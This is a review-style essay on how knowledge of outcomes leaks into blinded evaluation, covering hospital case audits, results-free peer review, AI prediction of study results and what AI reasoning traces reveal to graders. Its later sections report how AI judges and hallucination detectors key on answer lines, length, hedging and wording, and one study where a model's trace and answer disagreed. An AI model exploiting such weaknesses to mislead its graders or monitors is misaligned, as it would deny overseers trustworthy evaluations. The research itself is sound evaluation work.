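Entries in a case record must be filtered by when they were written, because a note headed "14:00" may date from midnight, after the patient collapsed. But removing late notes may lose the only account of what the doctor was thinking. Readings that a monitor stores automatically aren't written after the fact, but they don't explain anyone's reasoning.

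How thoroughly staff document a birth may also depend on its outcome. In the Norwegian audit, the records showed whether a paediatrician had attended the birth for all 16 babies who died after labour began, but left this out for 5 of the 23 who survived. With so few births this could be chance, but it would make sense for staff to document a birth more carefully once they know somebody will investigate it. A reviewer who noticed the pattern could take a gap in the notes as a sign that the baby had lived.

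### Summaries by someone who knows the ending

A short summary solves several of these problems because it hides the thickness of the full record and its writer can choose where it ends. But the writer has usually read the whole record. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, set two conditions for a blinded assessment in a clinical trial. The assessors must not know the treatment, and nobody who knows it may have shaped the information they receive. In their example, a researcher who knows which drug a patient took overstates or understates parts of a side effect when describing it for a blinded committee.

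The Norwegian audit met the first condition but not the second. Solveig Bjellmo wrote the summaries for the outside obstetricians and was also one of the two people who judged the births from the full records. Nothing suggests that she slanted the summaries, but someone who knows that a baby died and thinks the staff responded too slowly to its heart rate may well give the heart rate an extra sentence. The obstetricians also received copies of the original heart traces, so they could check the summaries against them. This mattered because a poor response to the heart rate was the main criticism in six of the seven deaths with suboptimal care.

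If the writer knows the outcome, the extra sentence may reveal it, which is leakage. The sentence may also make the care look worse to a reader who never suspects that the baby died. A guess test can detect the leak but not the slant, because a reader can adopt the writer's opinion of the care without learning of the death.

CAP's vignette writers followed fixed headings and strict rules on wording, and they did not see the death certificate. A urologist compared a random fifth of each writer's vignettes with the original records. Launay's team used a template to rebuild the timed observations without the diagnosis or the outcome. A template leaves less to the writer's judgment, but it omits whatever its designer didn't think of, including the occasional remark that explains why a doctor hesitated.

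A blinded committee can't correct a biased report if the report is all it sees. In MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of a procedure for stroke, a research nurse telephoned 500 patients after 90 days and scored their disability. She wasn't told who had received the procedure, but patients could mention it. A committee of neurologists then scored the same patients from her written reports. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, found that the committee changed her score for 53 patients (10.6%), never by more than one point and about equally in both groups. They concluded that the committee had added little.

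That is good evidence that the nurse applied the scale consistently, but weaker evidence that knowing the treatment never influenced her, because any influence on what she wrote down would have reached the committee too. The researchers recognise this and consider the patient's own words essential in such reports. They also recommend recording the interviews and asking assessors to guess the treatment, neither of which MR CLEAN did. In REVASCAT, another stroke trial, hospital staff scored the patients. Their scores were wrong for 32% of patients and made the treatment look more effective.

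Sometimes it is better to ask evaluators a more factual question than to try to blind them. Kahan's team describes TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion for patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. Every patient in a hospital came under the same policy, so nobody there could write a case summary without knowing which policy the patient was under. The researchers gave up on a blinded committee and, instead of relying on symptoms, counted further bleeding only if a doctor had seen it during an internal examination or confirmed it by surgery or a scan. They may therefore have missed further bleeding in a few patients who were too ill for any of these procedures. Case reviewers could similarly check when a patient received antibiotics before judging whether the care was good, though much of what they are needed to judge can't be turned into a factual question like that.

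The person who writes a case record may also be the person under review. *Unexpected deaths after endocrine surgery* describes Australia's national audit of surgical deaths, which starts with a form that the treating surgeon fills in. A surgeon from another hospital reviews the form with identifying details removed. If the reviewer finds the form sufficient and sees no problem with the care, the review ends and nobody outside the hospital reads the case notes. Every patient in the audit has died, so the reviewer already knows the outcome and the form can't leak it. But if the treating surgeon leaves out a warning sign, the reviewer loses information that was available when the decisions were made, and has no way to notice that it is missing.

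## What research manuscripts give away

Authors who submit a finished paper for results-free review have usually written its introduction and methods after seeing their data, so those parts may still contain clues to what they found.

Referees who pick up such clues may judge the same methods differently. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney gave referees manuscripts with identical introductions and methods but different results. Referees rated manuscripts with positive results nearly twice as highly as those with negative results, even for the quality of their methods.

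A study's decision-time information is what the researchers knew before they had any data. It includes a plan to recruit 200 people and a rule for stopping early, but not the fact that they stopped after 137, which could hint at the result.

### Clues in the methods section

A referee can't infer much from the shortfall alone when a team planned for 200 participants and stopped at 137. The team may have checked the data early and found a clear effect, run out of money, or decided that the treatment was hopeless. An extension is more revealing. If the team planned for 200 and tested 260, the effect may have fallen just short of statistical significance at 200, because a team with a clear result has little reason to pay for 60 more people. If the team then wrote the study up, the extra participants may well have made the effect significant.

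Exclusions can also reveal a result. Suppose a team writes in its methods section that it dropped four participants for unusually slow responses, but the original plan contains no such rule. A referee may suspect that the effect was significant only without those four participants.

The practices behind both clues are well documented. Button and colleagues list adding participants, removing outliers and switching the outcome measure among the ways researchers arrive at a significant result. They cite a survey of 2,000 psychologists in which over half admitted not reporting everything they measured. However, the idea that referees infer the result from such details is only an argument. Many papers probably leave the details out, for example by reporting a sample of 260 without saying that 60 of those people were added later.

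An unplanned robustness test, which repeats an analysis with different choices to see whether the result holds, may also be a clue. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, point out that authors with a significant effect can strengthen their case by showing that it survives many versions of the analysis. Authors with no significant effect (a null result) gain little from this and do better to show that their study was large enough to detect one. A methods section with eight alternative analyses therefore suggests a positive result, while a late check on whether the study could detect an effect suggests a null one.

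In a study published by Findley's team, researchers found that images of an authoritarian leader did not affect support for the regime in the United Arab Emirates. They then ran extra tests to see whether a small sample or poor measurement could explain the null result. This shows that a null result can change what authors test, but nobody asked referees whether they could infer the result from the tests.

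In a paper with several studies, the design of a later study can reveal an earlier result. If Study 2 is designed to explain why an effect is stronger in older people, Study 1 presumably found that it was. This claim, too, rests on argument, but it is hard to see how a referee could miss the clue. An editor cannot easily remove it, because the result of Study 1 is the reason for running Study 2.

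The hypothesis itself may reveal even more, because some researchers rewrite theirs to match what they found, a practice called HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). A prediction that a drug will reduce anxiety in women but not in men, with little theory behind it, may be the finding restated. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, cite a comparison in which the first hypothesis was not confirmed in 4% of ordinary psychology articles and 56% of registered reports. HARKing probably explains part of that gap, but journals also reject null results, researchers often don't write them up, and they may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas.

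Someone who guessed that every ordinary psychology article had confirmed its first hypothesis would be right 96% of the time, so a high rate of correct guesses wouldn't prove that the results had leaked.

How much a clue changes a referee's estimate depends on what she already expects. Suppose 90% of a journal's manuscripts report positive results. A clue that is three times as common in positive papers raises her estimate of the chance that a paper is positive from 90% to 96%, while one that is three times as common in null papers lowers it to 75%. So when most papers are positive, a clue to a null result changes her estimate more than an equally strong clue to a positive one.

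### Clues outside the manuscript

A referee who searches for the title may find the whole paper online as a preprint, posted before peer review. Preprints are common enough that Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) had to discard 95 candidate papers from *BioStudyBench*, a test of AI models on new biomedical research, because earlier preprints existed. Findley and colleagues concluded that results-free review won't work for papers that have already circulated. But keeping a paper out of circulation also has a drawback. They found some of their submissions less polished than usual, perhaps because the authors had not been able to present the work and get comments.

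If authors can choose between results-free and ordinary review, their choice may hint at the results. Findley and colleagues argue that referees may expect a weak or null result from a paper on the results-free track, because authors with such results have the most to gain from hiding them. Button, Clark and colleagues report in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial* that 14 of the first 50 papers (28%) submitted during a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology* took the results-free route.

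To see how much this choice could reveal, suppose that 20% of a journal's submissions have null results, and that half of those authors choose the results-free track but only 22.5% of the others do. The track then receives 28% of submissions, and 36% of its papers have null results. A referee who knew this should raise their estimate of the chance of a null result from 20% to 36% before reading the paper. Like a hospital's policy of reviewing mostly bad outcomes, this clue changes what referees expect of every paper on the track equally. It would disappear if the journal sent every submission through results-free review.

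### Registered reports and data that already exist

A registered report avoids most of these leaks because referees judge it before there is a result. Chambers and Tzavella describe two stages. In the first, the authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the referees approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. In the second, the authors do the research and submit the complete paper.

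Referees can see the results at the second stage, so the safeguard is a rule rather than blinding. They check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reopen debate about the theory, hypotheses or methods. The first submission may include pilot data, which can suggest what the main study will find. That isn't leakage, because the authors had the same data when they settled the design.

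Chambers and Tzavella note that results-free review does not stop authors from fitting hypotheses to their results or reporting selectively, since they already know what they found. But it works for finished studies and doesn't delay new ones, whereas the first stage of a registered report typically delays the research by several months.

The safeguard is weaker when a registered report uses data that already exist, such as a national health survey. The authors may have looked at the data before writing their plan, and a referee may have analysed the same data or read a paper by someone who did. It is harder for an editor to check whether someone has opened a data file than whether an experiment has taken place.

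Referees may also know an earlier result from the same data. The journals *Cortex* and *Infant and Child Development* publish Verification Reports, in which researchers reanalyse an earlier study's data to check its findings. Referees judge the methods without seeing the new result, but they can read the original one. If the study is well known and nobody has questioned it, they may reasonably expect the reanalysis to reach the same result.

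### What the journal pilots can show about leaks

In 2015, the journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review for a special issue edited by Findley's team. Authors could submit either a plan for a study or a completed study without its results. Those with completed studies had to document that they had not posted or circulated the results anywhere a referee could find them. Of the 19 submissions, 10 went to referees and 3 were accepted.

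All three accepted papers were written before their authors knew the results. Two teams collected their data only after peer review, and the third had not yet analysed its data on Brazilian courts that audit local governments. These papers were closer to registered reports than to finished papers with the results cut out. Their text could not reflect findings the authors didn't have, so they can't show how well cutting the results works.

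The editors also doubted that authors could remove the results from some kinds of research. In a historical case study, for example, describing the evidence may already be part of the argument. The special issue received no qualitative submissions, so the editors could not test this.

The *BMC Psychology* pilot is more relevant because it dealt with finished papers. Referees first recommended whether to accept a paper in principle, then saw the full version. The journal could reverse its decision only if the results or discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without good reason.

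Neither team reports asking referees to guess the results. The measures for the *BMC Psychology* pilot include the share of accepted papers with positive, unclear and null results, the quality of the methods, the time taken and how willing people were to take part. Its referees later saw the full paper, so the journal could have asked them beforehand how likely they thought the main hypothesis was to have held up. Asking referees of registered reports the same question would give a rough benchmark, because they can rely only on what was knowable before the study.

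### Predicting a result from a description

Other researchers have tested whether people and AI models can predict a result from a description of the study. They mostly wanted to know whether AI could help scientists choose which experiments to run, but the task is similar to the guess test that the journal pilots lacked.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. A language model summarised each idea from its published paper and was told not to mention any results. Human specialists and an AI system then predicted which idea in a pair had done better on a set of standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and the researchers took their majority vote. The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers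 had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search engine for older papers.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that uses 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases", and experts had to pick the real one. For the AI models, the researchers measured how well each model predicted each version, word by word, and counted the better-predicted version as its choice.

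Three related tests appeared in 2026. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also used pairs of AI research ideas, but asked which had done better on one benchmark. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists described the set-ups of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taking care not to reveal the outcomes. Li's team gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's knowledge cut-off.

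| Test | What evaluators had to predict | Experts' accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two AI research ideas did better | 48.9% of 45 pairs | 64.4% of the same pairs, 77% of all 1,585 |
| Luo and colleagues | Which of two abstracts was real | 63.4% | 81.4% on average |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two AI research ideas did better on one benchmark | Not tested | 77.1% for a small trained model, 61.1% for GPT-5 |
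| Sehwag and colleagues | The outcome of an experiment | About 20% | 14% to 26% |
| Li and colleagues | The direction and significance of an effect | Not tested | 83% of significant effects, 16% of null results |

The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable. Many SciPredict questions required a number or a written answer, so random guesses would rarely be right. In both tests of AI research ideas, a model's answer counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the pair. A model guessing at random would therefore score 25%, while a person guessing once per pair would score 50%.

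In Wen's test, the AI system beat the experts by only seven pairs out of 45, which could partly be luck. The researchers had also chosen those pairs to be difficult. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set is much stronger evidence that the summaries made the results predictable.

The experts did no better than a coin toss on the AI ideas and only moderately well on the abstracts, but they read short texts without the details that a methods section contains, such as changes to the sample size and follow-up studies. Their scores therefore offer only limited reassurance about results-free review. SciPredict also suggests that experts can foresee some results quite well. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered least predictable without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable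 they judged an outcome to be, though these were models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better.

### Knowledge, memory or wording

A model might predict a result because it knows the field, which doesn't involve a leak. The result has leaked if the model predicts it from memory of the published paper, or from a description whose writer knew the result and let it influence the text.

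Memory doesn't seem to explain most of the models' success. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, then tested them on BrainBench, whose abstracts date from 2023. The largest models did better than the human experts. GPT-6 Sol also correctly predicted 81% of the significant effects it reported not knowing about.

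Some of the small neuroscience models learned from text with every character in reverse order. They did as well as the models that learned from normal text, so a model doesn't have to read as people do to recognise the real abstract. It can succeed by learning statistical patterns, but these could be patterns in how the brain works or in how neuroscientists write, since reversing the text preserves both. The models' judgments of which abstracts were difficult also correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.09 on average, compared with 0.69 between models), so the experts seem to have relied on different patterns.

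In the original BrainBench study, the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the real or altered result. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with others from the same subfield. Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models were judging how well a result fitted the background and methods of its own study.

But the background in each abstract was written by people who already knew the result. If an abstract opens by explaining that a certain protein protects memory, it is probably leading up to a finding that losing the protein does harm. An altered version in which memory improves would look odd even to a reader who knew no neuroscience. Results-free review leaves this background in the manuscript. Researchers could separate the effect of these cues from that of knowing neuroscience by repeating the test with introductions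 from registered reports, which are written before there are any data.

The tests of AI research ideas have a similar weakness, because the summaries came from finished papers. Mule's team checked its test summaries by hand and corrected or removed those that still contained results or performance comparisons, so the instruction to leave out the results had evidently not always worked. Wen's team noticed a subtler problem. Papers describe their own idea in detail but often treat competing ideas briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the team summarised each competing idea from the paper that introduced it.

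Wen's team also tested whether its system relied on superficial differences between the ideas. The team used a language model to suggest traits that might distinguish the ideas the system picked, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the winning idea had the trait and 68.5% when it did not. For one trait, having a more detailed and technical description, the figures were 77.9% and 70.6%. Such traits can't account for most of the system's success, but they may have helped. Extra detail could leak the outcome if authors write more about ideas that worked, or it could be a fair clue if carefully developed ideas work better. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the system relied on misleading features.

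Mule's team found that rewording the winning idea made little difference to its trained models. One of the models also scored 67.5% on Wen's pairs, for which a different AI model had written the summaries. Both findings are evidence that the models don't rely on exact phrasing. But a reworded summary still contains the same details, and an author who knows the result may reveal it by choosing which details to include.

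In a test on unpublished ideas, Wen's system was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs from a study whose results had never appeared online. The system therefore couldn't have remembered the results, although with so few pairs the score could still be luck. The wording of the descriptions may also have revealed the results, because Wen's team took the descriptions from write-ups that researchers produced after running the experiments.

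The biomedical test had the least room for clues in the wording because GPT-6 Sol saw only a short question. Another AI model had written the questions from the papers' records, with instructions to avoid results and revealing phrases such as "risk factor". GPT-6 Sol still did well, especially on heavily used data. It correctly predicted 87% of the significant effects in studies of NHANES, a US health survey, and 93% in studies of CHARLS, a survey of older people in China. It predicted 62% in a group of genetic studies whose methods vary more. An AI judge may therefore be able to largely foresee the result of a registered report that reuses a popular dataset, even if nobody has leaked it.

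Part of this success came from expecting almost every study to find something. GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 61% of the 104 papers that had found none and for at least 83% of the papers that had found one, so it could tell to some extent from the question alone which studies would succeed. That difference of at least 22 points could serve as the benchmark if an AI judge took a guess test on full results-free manuscripts of the same papers.

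## What AI reasoning traces give away

A grader who reads a model's reasoning trace may be able to work out the model's answer and whether it was right, even if both were hidden from her. Knowing the answer reveals whether it was right only if she has the answer key or can solve the problem herself. If a trace ends in "204", for example, a grader who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell from that number whether the model succeeded.

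When a model writes its trace before anyone checks the answer, nothing in the trace can come from the result. A long or hesitant trace is then no more a leak than the 91-year-old patient's septic shock, though it can still bias a grader who expects a wrong answer and marks down steps that were sound. (Traces written with the answer already known are a different matter.)

### How soon the answer appears

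In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of one model's trace another model needs to give the right answer. Three stronger models solved a set of problems, and the researchers cut each trace into ten roughly equal parts. Four weaker models then received each problem with the first part of the trace, then the first two parts, and so on. In one condition they had to answer at once, and in the other they could continue the reasoning first.

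When given the whole trace, the weaker models did almost as well as the models that had written it. The average gap was 0.2 percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. It was 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 3.6 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The weakest model solved 16% of the AIME problems unaided, compared with 70% to 84% for the models that wrote the traces. A reader can therefore find the answer in a complete trace without being able to do the mathematics.

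For AIME, the researchers also searched each trace for the first appearance of the correct number. When the readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after that point. In one example, the number appeared in the seventh of the ten parts, so deleting only the final line would have left it visible. The search may place some answers too early, because a small number such as 12 can appear in a calculation before the model has reached a conclusion.

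Cutting the trace before the answer appears doesn't reliably hide it either. When the readers could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the number had appeared. They would have solved some of these problems anyway, since their unaided scores ranged from 16% to 46%. But Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 partial traces that didn't contain the answer and still enabled a reader to solve a problem it had failed unaided. In 235 of them the trace mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations, and in 234 it supplied partial results. (Another model did the sorting, and it matched the researchers' judgment in 42 of 50 checks.)

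Much of a good grader's work is following the steps of an argument to see where they lead. A reader who reaches the conclusion of a sound argument this way isn't exploiting a leak, and an editor could prevent it only by removing the reasoning.

The other two tests show that what a trace gives away depends a lot on the reader and the form of the answer. When readers had to answer at once on MMLU-Pro, 64% of their first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer, probably because they already knew something about the subject. A ZebraLogic answer has many parts, such as who lives in which house, so an editor can't remove it by deleting a single line. On average, readers who had to answer at once first got the whole solution right when 83% of its parts had appeared, while those who could continue reasoning needed only 38%.

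### Recovering an answer after somebody removes it

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, deleted the answer from a trace wherever it appeared word for word. They then asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to name the answer from the edited trace twice, once with the original question and once without it. Their score is the share of cases where the two guesses agreed. Both guesses could be wrong, so the score doesn't measure how often the second model recovered the deleted answer. But a score near zero means the trace alone revealed very little.

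The team trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded it only for right answers. The score fell on 17 of the 40, in some cases to nearly zero, because the traces had become vague plans with no working. For eight of the low-scoring puzzles, the team then first trained the model on 512 detailed explanations by a stronger model, which raised the final score from below 0.1 to about 0.75.

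If a reasoning trace sets out its steps clearly enough for a grader to check, the grader can often work out the answer even after it has been deleted. A vague trace hides the answer better but gives the grader little to judge.

Even when a trace states a conclusion, the model may have given a different answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put questions to several models and then challenged their answers eight times with remarks such as "Are you sure?" An AI judge read each trace without the question and named the option the trace settled on. In one case, Qwen3-32B reasoned to option C, the correct location of some tissue in the throat, and then answered D. When this model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still supported the right option about half the time (34 of 67 cases on one set of questions and 20 of 40 on another).

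The researchers checked 100 of these mismatched traces with a second judge, GPT-4o. It named the same option as the first judge in 86, declined to name one in 13 and chose a different option in 1. The two judges agreed on 90% to 100% of the traces that matched the model's answer. So a judge can usually read the conclusion from the trace alone, but a guess test should specify whether the judge is guessing that conclusion or the submitted answer. The two probably differ much less often without an insistent user.

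Deleting the answer throughout the trace removes more information than deleting only the last line, but much remains. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models 158 short problems, each a slightly altered version of an original question, with varying amounts of help. The table shows the average for the five models tested in every condition.

| Help given with the problem | Correct answers |
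|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| Reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| Reasoning with every mention of the answer masked | 57.9% |
| Reasoning with the answer left in | 77.0% |
| The answer alone | 89.5% |

The full reasoning raised accuracy by 48 points. Masking the answer cut that gain to 29 points, and deleting the sentences that gave the answer away cut it to 18. Wu and colleagues take the decline as evidence that models rely on the stated answer more than on the reasoning. The remaining 18 points matter more for blinding, because the reasoning still helped readers towards the answer after a thorough edit. Some of that help is legitimate, since sound steps point towards the right answer. But the models that wrote the reasoning had already received the correct answer, so their wording may also have hinted at it.

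### What mentions of the answer do to confidence

Masking can also remove a misleading sign. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, measuring a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. They scored how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0 meaning no better than chance. On 3,900 questions where the trace mentioned the answer, the score was 0.50 when the model answered without reasoning and 0.14 when it reasoned first.

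The researchers then masked every exact mention of the answer in the trace and measured the confidence again, and the score rose to 0.475. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions themselves were the main reason the score had been low. The more often a trace repeated its answer, the more confident the model became, even when the answer was wrong.

Repetition of this kind gives a grader evidence that the model had committed to an answer, but not that the answer was right. Welch and colleagues tested a model's confidence in its own answers and did not test a separate judge, so we can only guess whether repetition sways an AI judge in the same way. Masking random words made the confidence score much worse on a test of mathematics with pictures, perhaps because the masks destroyed steps the model needed.

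### Length

Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 traces from one model, Qwen3-8B, which attempted each of 60 AIME problems 100 times. On the 2024 problems, the median trace was 5,752 words when the answer was right and 14,898 when it was wrong. The gap was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the median was 2,220 words for right answers and 3,468 for wrong ones.

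Much of this could reflect difficulty, since hard problems take longer and also produce more errors. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem. The study used existing records of people and six reasoning models working on three kinds of task.

On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces from the four models with the most data were longer than right ones by a raw difference of 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. If the lengths follow a bell curve on that scale, a random wrong trace is longer than a random right one 85% to 99% of the time. But when different models attempted the same puzzle, the wrong traces were only about 31% longer. On INTUIT, which asks about everyday physical and social situations, they were about 39% longer.

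Trace length is an unreliable sign of error on Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations. Wrong traces were again longer overall, but when Wang compared only the models' attempts at the same problem, the right traces were about 36% longer. When the comparison also included people's attempts, the wrong traces were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors, so the direction of the effect is unsettled.

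*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), also found that trace length helps to predict errors only in some conditions. With DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did so on Omni-MATH, where the models got about 70% of the problems right, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, where they got about 9% right.

A grader who is used to human work may also take a model's long trace as a good sign, when it is a bad one. When people attempted the same H-ARC puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, partly because some people gave up early. A long attempt by a person is therefore a mildly good sign on these puzzles.

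The length of a reasoning trace is weak evidence of poor reasoning, even where it predicts errors well. Some of the length comes from the problem's difficulty, which the grader can already see from the problem itself. The rest suggests that the model struggled, but it doesn't show which step went wrong, and a grader who has checked every step has little reason to take off points for length.

### Hedging

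Vanhoyweghen's team found that words expressing uncertainty, such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard", were the strongest indicators of a wrong answer among the signs they tested. Wang counted phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", and compared traces of similar length. On H-ARC, wrong traces contained 0.43 more such phrases per 1,000 characters than right ones. That is about four extra phrases in a trace of 10,000 characters, which a program can count but a human reader could easily miss.

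On Cortes, Wang found no clear difference in hedging. The estimate was in the same direction as on H-ARC, but with so few errors it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.33), so hedging may be a sign of error there too. Repetition did differ on Cortes. The rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher when the answer was wrong. On H-ARC, repetition showed no clear difference, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. A grader who learned to recognise errors on one task could look for the wrong sign on the other.

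Whether hedging should count against the reasoning depends on what the model does next. If it writes that it is stuck and then picks an answer without further argument, there is a gap in the reasoning, but if it writes "wait" and then corrects a sum, the reasoning has improved. A grader who deducts points for every "hmm" would rate a careful trace below one that makes the same mistakes more confidently.

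### Backtracking

A model backtracks when it withdraws a conclusion, questions an assumption or restarts a derivation. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had Qwen3-8B divide its own traces into short segments and score each one from 0 to 100 for backtracking. No one checked the scores against human judgments, so they may reflect Qwen3-8B's own criteria for backtracking. The figures below count a segment as backtracking if it scored at least 20, 30 or 40, and the ranges show how the results vary across these three cut-offs.

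Almost every trace backtracked, including 93% to 96% of the correct ones on the 2024 problems, so a single backtrack is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. The first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in incorrect ones, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early repair is often compatible with success. But the incorrect traces were far longer. Relative to median length, the first backtrack came roughly a third of the way through a typical correct trace and a fifth of the way through a typical incorrect one. A reader who judges "early" by relative position could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who counts words.

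Whether backtracking persists is a better sign of a wrong answer than when it first appears. In the last twentieth of the trace, 21% to 25% of segments were backtracks when the answer was wrong, compared with 4% to 5% when it was right. On the 2025 problems, the figures were 13% to 15% and about 3%. Wrong traces also contained more clusters, meaning two or more backtracks that started within 500 words of each other. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces averaged about 4.7 clusters, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 for right traces.

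Late backtracks are about five times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones, and 27% of the answers to the 2024 problems were wrong. By a rough calculation, a reader who picks one segment from the end of a trace and finds a backtrack should raise the estimated chance of a wrong answer from 27% to about 65%.

The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of models and tests, but it was weaker on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-8B averaged 1.05 clusters in wrong traces and 0.77 in right ones. The main comparisons also pool problems of different difficulty, so they may overstate how much a grader who already knows a problem is hard could learn from backtracking.

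Late backtracking is arguably fairer evidence of poor reasoning than length is. If a model abandons its method just before the end and then states an answer, the trace may contain no complete argument for that answer, and the grader should say so. But if the last backtrack leads to a correct derivation, the grader should give full credit, even if the trace looked unpromising earlier.

### Testing whether a detector uses the reasoning

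Hallucination detectors are programs that estimate from a model's text whether its answer is wrong. A detector may seem to assess the reasoning when it relies on the final answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) devised two tests to check which one a detector uses, in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*.

The first test, FORCE, replaces the final answer in every trace with the true one, in a standard format. The second, REMOVE, deletes the lines that state the answer, such as those beginning "Final Answer:". Neither changes the rest of the reasoning, and the detector must still predict whether the model's original answer was right. A detector that relies on the reasoning should still work in both tests.

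The researchers tested eight detectors on every combination of five models and four sets of problems, 20 in all. For each question, the model wrote ten traces, and the detector used all ten to produce one score. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

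One of the simpler detectors checks only how often the final answers match. The answers always match under FORCE, so it scored exactly 50% in all 20 combinations, as it should. RACE, a more elaborate detector, compares the reasoning across traces and checks whether each trace is coherent and fits its answer. The table compares RACE with TRACT, a scorer the team built from simple features of wording and step length.

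| Detector | Task | Model | AUC under FORCE | AUC under REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Tracking swapped objects | Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 55% |
| RACE | Tracking swapped objects | Nemotron-30B | 28% | 76% |
| RACE | Graduate-level science | Gemma-3-27B | 24% | 59% |
| RACE | Average of all 20 combinations | All five | 53% | 60% |
| TRACT | Tracking swapped objects | Nemotron-30B | 84% | 84% |
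| TRACT | Tracking swapped objects | Amazon Nova Pro | 45% | 45% |
| TRACT | Average of all 20 combinations | All five | 67% | 68% |

In the first row, RACE ranked the cases well when every trace ended in the true answer, but barely better than chance when the announcement was removed. One possible reason is that FORCE in effect shows the detector the right answer. If the reasoning leads to 12 and the last line says 15, the mismatch suggests that the model's own answer was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the same model on the science questions, RACE's AUC under FORCE was 24%, far enough below 50% that it mostly ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 76%, but RACE's direction changed from one combination to another, so a user wouldn't know when to reverse them.

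Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that several detectors respond more to how the answer appears than to the reasoning. The instability in the table supports this conclusion. They also showed each detector the science traces one step at a time, and RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared.

REMOVE is a weaker test than its name suggests because it deletes only lines that match a list of patterns. A sentence such as "that leaves 12 apples" can survive in the trace. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a detector that groups the ten responses by meaning scored 50% under FORCE but as much as 80% under REMOVE. Perhaps it was still finding answers in the remaining text, which would fit the AIME traces Cheng's team studied, where the answer could appear well before the end.

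### What wording and step lengths can reveal

TRACT uses 11 features, including the number of question marks, whether hedging increases as the trace goes on, how much step length varies, and whether the ten traces use the same words at the middle and at the end. It doesn't need a second language model. Its scores under FORCE and REMOVE are nearly the same because it discards the announcement lines before it starts, so this stability isn't evidence that it detects good reasoning. Zollicoffer's team says that TRACT doesn't check the logic of any step.

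Its predictions of errors without the announced answer are more informative. The average AUC was 68%, well above chance, so style alone often carries some information about whether an answer was right. But AUCs ranged from 45% to 84%, with both extremes on the task of tracking swapped objects but from different models, so a result from one model is a poor guide to the next.

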